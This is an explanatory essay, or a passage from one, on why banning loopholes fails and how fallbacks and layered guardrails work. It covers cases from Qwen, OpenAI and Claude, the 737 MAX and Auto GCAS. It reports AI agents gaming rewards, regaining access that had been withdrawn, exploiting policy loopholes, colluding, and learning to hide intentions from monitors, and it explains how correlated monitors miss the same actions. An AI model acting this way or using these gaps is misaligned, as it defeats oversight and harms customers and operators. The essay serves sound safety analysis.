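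The closest match to Yudkowsky's pattern is in the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026). The developers trained a model on real programming faults and removed the later versions of each project, which contained the answers. As training continued, the model found new ways to get the answers from public copies on the internet. The developers then blocked every call that combined a link to a code repository with a network-access command. They didn't cut off the network entirely because the model needed it to install software and read documentation. When they inspected the runs by hand, the shortcuts had effectively disappeared.

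### The debate of 2019

LeCun replied to this kind of argument in a public online debate in 2019. His main opponent was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. If a person might switch the robot off, and the robot can disable that person first, disabling the person is part of its best plan. The goal of fetching coffee is enough to lead to this plan, even if the robot has no survival instinct.

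LeCun answered that anyone clever enough to build a very intelligent machine would know to include safeguards, just as nobody would build a car without brakes. He accepted that designers cannot predict every effect of an objective, so he said they must be able to change it when a bad effect appears, as societies do with laws and companies with products. He expected this to be easier with machines than with people, because engineers can edit a machine's objective directly. As an example, he said that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had taken measures against clickbait.

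Russell thought the same example proved his own point, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. He added that fossil fuel companies, which he described as profit maximisers, had foreseen global warming decades earlier and outmanoeuvred everyone who tried to restrain them. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, agreed with LeCun that people have more control over machines than over each other. But he worried that more capable agents would find it easier to exploit badly written objectives. Each mistake would then do more harm, he feared, and people would have less time to react.

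There is evidence for both sides. The Qwen developers ended the shortcuts with one broader rule, at least in the runs they inspected, which is the kind of repair LeCun had in mind. A reader's comment on *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes a counterexample from the 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which designed fleets for a naval war game. After Eurisko exploited a rule about swapping damaged warships with ships in the rear, the organisers changed the rules, but their changes opened more loopholes than they closed. One new loophole let a damaged ship sink itself so that it wouldn't slow the fleet.

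OpenAI had a similar experience in July 2026, shortly before its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Rogero, the company withdrew the access the agents had gained to an internal service and fixed the flaws they had used. Days later, the agents found another way to communicate through the same service.

Refining the rules after a harm occurs is a poor method when even one occurrence would be too many. LeCun thought people would have to deliberately design any threat to humanity's existence, so he did not expect one to arise by accident. His confidence in refining the rules depends heavily on that belief.

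### Approved lists and human confirmation

Arbital recommends that an AI system choose only from approved strategies, rather than from everything that hasn't been banned. This would have saved the passengers in the refund example, but approving each step does not amount to approving the whole sequence. Claude Opus 4.5 used only permitted steps when it upgraded a ticket and then changed the flight. The airline could store the original fare and refuse changes to any ticket sold as basic economy, but this rule would also turn away a customer who had genuinely paid for a better ticket.

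An approved item also needs an exact meaning. "Rebook stranded passengers faster" could include putting them on the next departure, even if it doesn't go to their destination.

Human confirmation covers routes to harm that no list anticipated. Arbital concedes that the happiness system might remain safe if it always checked new plans with its users and never deceived them, but advises against relying on this. A person can approve only what they see and understand. Rogero recalls an early simulated claw that was supposed to grasp a ball but fooled a human observer by hovering in front of it. OpenAI advises users to supervise the agent's work, but Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* argues that users with little knowledge of programming would probably not notice that the agent had gone too far until the damage was done.

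### Optimising less

A system that searches less thoroughly will find fewer gaps, but this alone may not be enough. Suppose the refund agent picks at random from all routes that score at least 6. It then chooses a harmful one 80% of the time, and 50% of the time after the three bans. Settling for a good-enough option is safe only if most such options are harmless.

A better design would have the agent choose at random from the best-scoring tenth of the actions that experienced staff would take, with each action weighted by how often staff take it. If staff take a certain harmful action once in 10,000 decisions, the agent will take it at most once in 1,000, however well it scores. This limit does not help with harm that staff do routinely, such as leaving claims unanswered. It also excludes the clever new solutions that are a main reason for using a capable system.

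Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected in a comment on Arbital that a system built to maximise something while avoiding a list of bad cases seemed doomed, so sensible designers would not build one. He preferred systems that do not maximise any explicitly defined goal. Yudkowsky replied that he expected such systems to end up maximising something anyway. Current language models fit Christiano's description, since they have no written objective when they answer a customer, but one of them still found the loopholes in the airline's policy.

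### Training a system to care about the purpose

*nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* suggests treating each ban as an example of a broader rule. A robot that is forbidden to break white, blue or red vases should infer that it shouldn't break any vases. Something similar worked for Claude Opus 4.5, which stopped using loopholes in the airline's policy after Anthropic added that the policy was meant to prevent any path to a modification.

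Instructions are less effective when the reward favors breaking them. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), researchers trained four models on programming tasks with exploitable tests. Prohibitions in the prompt delayed and reduced reward hacking but did not prevent it. One model could still identify the shortcuts as reward hacks, but described its own use of them as preventing reward hacking.

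Training can greatly change a model's behaviour and still leave related faults in place. Claude Opus 5 joined or proposed price cartels in all six of its competitive Vending-Bench games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, but still lied to suppliers and refused refunds to customers. Thaman found that models with almost no exploits on standard tasks used exploits more often on harder versions, where they may be unable to find an honest solution. Rogero describes a similar limit in Anthropic's research, in which training on human feedback removed misbehaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

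It is also hard to confirm that training has worked. According to Rogero, when developers penalise a model for revealing bad intentions in its written reasoning, it may learn to hide them and keep cheating. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because it meant OpenAI could detect the problem. If future models show far fewer signs of misbehaviour, METR may become more worried, since the models could have learned to avoid detection.

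## Fallbacks and several layers of guardrails

Engineers can use a controller that they cannot confirm is safe if a simpler controller is ready to take over. Suppose a trained model flies a delivery drone, and a small program checks the drone's position and speed several times a second. If the drone gets too close to a building, the program hands control to a basic autopilot that can only brake and hover. Control engineers call this design the Simplex architecture and the general approach *run-time assurance*. *GURU* (2026) credits the Simplex architecture to Sha (2001).

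The introduction *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the usual parts of a run time assurance system: an unverified controller, a monitor, a verified backup and a switch between the two controllers. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the backup need not do everything the main controller does. The backup autopilot in the example never delivers a parcel, so it can be simple enough to verify.

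In principle, the company can then retrain the model without repeating the proof. But *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) warns that a widely used way of certifying these systems violates the conditions that allow this. This could happen if engineers measure a safety margin while the old model is flying, because the margin may be too small for a new model that flies differently.

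### What has to be proved about the switch

*Certified Control* (2021) defines the *recovery region* as the states from which the backup can always regain control and keep the system safe. A drone that has not yet hit a wall but is too fast to stop is already outside this region, so the monitor must act earlier. A proof that the drone stays safe needs four conditions:

1. From any state in the recovery region, the backup keeps the drone safe indefinitely.
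2. If the monitor leaves the model in control, the drone will still be in the recovery region at the next check, whatever the model does.
3. The monitor's margins cover the errors in its measurements.
4. The monitor and the backup run on time in every cycle.

The drone starts in the recovery region. At each check, either the model keeps control and the second condition applies, or the backup takes over and the first condition applies.

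The second condition determines when to switch. Suppose the drone flies towards a wall at 10 m/s and the backup can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs 10 m to stop. The monitor checks every 0.2 seconds. Between checks, the model could accelerate at 5 m/s², which would take the drone 2.1 m closer and raise its speed to 11 m/s. It would then need another 12.1 m to stop, so the monitor must switch once the wall is within 14.2 m. If it switched only within 10 m, a check at 10.1 m would leave the model in control, and the drone could hit the wall at 6.4 m/s even if the backup braked fully from the next check.

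The fourth condition is easy to overlook. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If the monitor, the backup and the model all run on one computer, a crash of that computer leaves the drone with no working controller.

Some backups are too complicated to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance verification with checks during operation. In a design of this kind, the backup repeatedly generates complete manoeuvres, and the system stores the latest one that passed a safety check. If a new one fails, the system can still carry out the stored one. Mehmood and colleagues prove their architecture safe and apply it to groups of F-16 fighter jets, where neural networks avoid collisions even though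 they occasionally issue unsafe commands.

### The F-16's ground collision system

Real F-16s carry a fallback system for their pilots, called Auto GCAS. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, 75% of F-16 fatalities happen when a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Auto GCAS predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. If a crash is imminent and the pilot doesn't react, it rolls the aircraft upright, climbs at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and then returns control.

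In *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro describes a student who lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g. The jet fell from over three miles to under 4,400 feet while the instructor shouted at the student to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the jet up with less than four seconds left.

The timing depends on how steeply the aircraft is diving. At 200 m/s, a 5 g pull curves the path upwards with a radius of about 1,000 m. If rolling upright takes one second, the aircraft loses about 240 m of height recovering from a 30° dive and about 680 m from a 60° dive. Level flight over flat ground needs no recovery height, so a pilot can fly low without triggering the system.

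The Air Force ranked the requirements for its collision-avoidance system in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. Not interfering ranks above preventing collisions because a system that pulled up during every low attack would be useless in combat. Pilots can also override the system.

The Air Force Research Laboratory credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, and says it can prevent 98% of this type of fatality. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*. These counts are good evidence that the fallback works in real emergencies, but they leave out any crashes it failed to prevent. In May 2026, the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* reported that work to expand and upgrade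 the system was continuing.

The problem suits a fallback unusually well. The ground stays where the map puts it, and climbing is nearly always safe.

### When no fallback is safe

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that run-time assurance works only while the system is controllable. It cannot undo a collision or respond to a hazard that no sensor can detect. Even a controllable system may have no safe action available.

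A car that stops in the fast lane blocks the traffic behind it. A driver at 30 m/s who takes a second to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 105 m to stop, which may be further than they can see round a bend. Pulling over is often better, but it requires working steering and accurate information about the surroundings. The Cruise taxi that dragged a pedestrian while pulling over lacked that information.

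A robot arm that cuts power to its motors may drop what it is holding. Engineers can fit a gripper with springs that keep it closed when the power fails, but that gripper will also stay closed on a trapped hand.

Refusing can also do harm. Suppose a parent tells an assistant that a child has swallowed some tablets and asks what to do. A filter that blocks questions about poisons may send a standard refusal and waste time. A prewritten message with the emergency number would be a much better fallback for the parent, but it might be no use to a doctor who has already called for help and needs to know a dose.

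Engineers therefore have to choose a fallback for each situation and keep it available. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a system with several backups. The system permits an action if at least one backup could still recover afterwards, and if several could, it prioritizes the fastest. Having several backups allows more actions than having one, but gives engineers more to verify.

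A fallback can also disappear gradually. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that most run-time filters focus on immediate dangers such as collisions and do not check whether the vehicle can still complete its mission. A drone could avoid every building but drain its battery on the detours until it can no longer hover. Its safe set should include only states with enough charge to land.

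### Guardrails that conflict

Two guardrails can leave no permitted action even when each can be satisfied on its own. For example, a car might have to brake at 6 m/s² or more to avoid hitting the car in front, but at 4 m/s² or less so that the lorry behind can stop in time.

Write *U*₁(*x*) for the actions that one guardrail permits in state *x*, and *U*₂(*x*) for those that the other permits. Proving that neither set is ever empty is not enough. Engineers have to prove that

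*U*₁(*x*) ∩ *U*₂(*x*) ≠ ∅ for every state *x* that the system can reach.

Rules for software can conflict in the same way. One rule may require an airline's agent to delete a customer's data within 30 days of a request, while another forbids it to delete payment records for seven years. The agent can't follow both when a customer who has paid for a ticket asks for deletion. Weld and Etzioni avoided such conflicts by using only constraints that an agent can satisfy by doing nothing, but here doing nothing breaks the first rule.

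The best remedy is to avoid states where the rules conflict. If the car leaves a longer gap in front, braking at 4 m/s² is always enough. Where conflicts can't be avoided, engineers have to rank the rules, as the Air Force did. The guarantee for a lower-ranked rule then doesn't cover cases where a higher-ranked rule overrides it.

Fallbacks in different machines can conflict too. Suppose two lorries drive in a convoy, and the rear one's fallback is safe only if the front one never brakes harder than 6 m/s². If the front one's fallback brakes at 8 m/s², the lorries could collide even if each had passed its own tests. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) therefore gives each component a contract that states what the component guarantees and what it assumes about the others. Engineers then have to prove that the contracts are compatible.

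### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had an automatic system called MCAS, which lowered the nose when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, according to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), Indonesia's official account of the crash of Lion Air flight 610. On 29 October 2018, the sensor in use read about 21° too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

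The single sensor met the certification rules because Boeing relied on the pilots as the fallback. Boeing assumed that they would respond within three seconds and could easily counter an unwanted correction, so it rated the failure as "major" in normal flight, one level below "hazardous". The rules allow a major failure up to once in 100,000 hours, but a hazardous one only once in 10 million. KNKT estimated that a sensor failed about once in a million hours, which met only the limit for major failures.

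The pilots on the aircraft's previous flight faced the same fault and needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand it. They then switched off the electric motor that MCAS was using and landed safely. The pilots of flight 610 never identified the problem. Boeing had not mentioned MCAS in their manuals, and the false reading that triggered it also distracted the pilots, who were supposed to stop it, by setting off a stall warning and making the speed and altitude displays disagree.

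Three design choices made MCAS harder to overcome. During development, Boeing raised the limit on each nose-down correction from 0.6° to 2.5° of tail movement, out of a maximum of 4.2°. MCAS could also act again five seconds after a pilot had adjusted the tail, so corrections that the pilot only partly reversed added up. Finally, pulling back on the control column normally stops the motor from pushing the nose down, but Boeing had to disable that guardrail while MCAS, itself a guardrail, was active.

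A second 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, this time in Ethiopia, killing 157 people after a false sensor reading triggered MCAS (AirlineGeeks, *Ethiopia Releases Final Boeing 737 MAX Accident Report, U.S. Authorities Question Report*). Ethiopian investigators blamed the reading on an electrical fault. The US accident investigator, NTSB (2023), concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had struck the sensor, but agreed about the role of MCAS.

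Boeing changed MCAS so that it acts only if both sensors agree, acts only once in response to a false reading, and never pushes harder than a pilot can counter with the control column. Requiring agreement makes MCAS unavailable when either sensor fails. Suppose each sensor fails on one flight in 100,000. If the failures are independent, both fail on only one flight in 10 billion, but at least one fails on about one in 50,000. Requiring agreement still makes sense when a wrong correction is more dangerous than a missing one. But the failures may not be independent. A repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor on flight 610, and it could make the same mistake on both of a plane's sensors.

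### The arithmetic of layers

*Defence in depth* means using several protections in case some fail. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that AI needs it because no single technique is safe enough. The benefit depends almost entirely on whether the layers fail independently.

Suppose three layers check an agent's actions, and each misses 1% of the harmful ones. If their errors are independent, all three miss the same harmful action with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's misses come from a cause that defeats all three layers at once. That cause alone lets through 0.1% of harmful actions, or one in a thousand.

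| Number of layers | Missed if errors are independent | Missed if a tenth of errors share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |

When the layers' misses share a cause, the third and fourth layers add almost no protection. *SAGE* (2026) proves more generally that engineers cannot certify a joint miss rate below the probability of the shared cause, however many layers they add. Halving the shared errors would reduce misses far more than adding a fourth layer. Extra layers also add false alarms, since any one of them can block an action. Three layers that each wrongly block 1% of harmless actions will together block about 3%, if those errors are independent.

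### Why layers fail together

Models trained on the same data can have the same gaps. If that data has no examples of a particular kind of fraud, a second model is unlikely to catch what the first one missed.

If several layers use the same sensor, one sensor error can make them all fail. For example, a robot's planner, distance rule and motion filter may all rely on one camera. If the camera misses a person in dark clothing, all three will allow the arm to move.

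A shared specification can mislead programmers even when they work separately. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 people independently write the same missile-defence program, and found that the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents and ran 48 versions on a million inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many of these failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

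Redundancy still helped when Ron and colleagues combined the versions in threes and let the majority decide. Average failures fell from 387 to 131 per million inputs, but their figures imply that the average would have fallen below one if the failures had been independent.

### Measurements of shared errors

AI models from different companies make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Better models may therefore miss less, but other models may also miss a larger share of what gets past them.

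Larger panels do not solve the problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models as judges of how sentences relate to each other and found that they provided about as much information as two independent judges. All nine were wrong on the same 5.1% of items. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that 67 models all failed the same 5.2% of problems on a mathematics test, more than twice the rate predicted from how often pairs of models fail together. Testing layers in pairs can therefore make a larger stack look safer than it is.

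These studies measured answers to questions, but Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested safeguards for agents' actions. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of the actions they should have blocked. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same action about 1.1% of the time, but this happened 5.2% of the time, almost five times as often. When a layer of fixed rules was combined with one AI judge, their errors were nearly independent. The rules matched patterns in the text of an action and used no AI model, so their weaknesses differed from the judge's.

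Other industries also combine different kinds of protection. *GURU* reports that in nuclear plants' digital controls, the main worry about shared failures is a software fault present in every identical copy, and the established defence is to use different designs. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) describes how the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, protects people from leaks of very cold gas with pressure relief, oxygen monitors, ventilation and restricted access. It cautions that using different methods makes the protections more likely to be independent but does not guarantee it. They might all depend on the same power supply, for example.

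### How much testing can confirm

If a system's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly 3/*n*.

To support a claim of one failure in a million, engineers therefore need three million trials without a failure. If each trial with a robot takes a minute, the testing takes nearly six years of continuous operation. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million trials.

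Auto GCAS shows how little even a large physical test can establish by itself. Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 test flights without a failure, which puts an upper bound on the failure rate of about 0.18%, or one in 560 recoveries. That bound assumes independent trials, but there were about sixteen recoveries per flight, which must often have shared the same aircraft and weather.

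Testing the layers separately provides no evidence that they fail independently. If each of three layers catches 300 harmful actions out of 300, the upper bound on each miss rate is 1%. Multiplying the three bounds gives one in a million, but this assumes independence. To confirm the combined rate without that assumption, engineers would have to run all three layers on the same three million harmful actions and find none that got past all of them.

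The bound also holds only under the conditions of the test. Yang's rule layer missed about 13% of the dangerous actions overall. It missed 53% of those in one collection, which covered areas the rules did not target, such as cloud computing, but was not designed to defeat them.

The bound also does not hold against an attacker, who may find the one harmful request in a million that gets past every layer and send it repeatedly.
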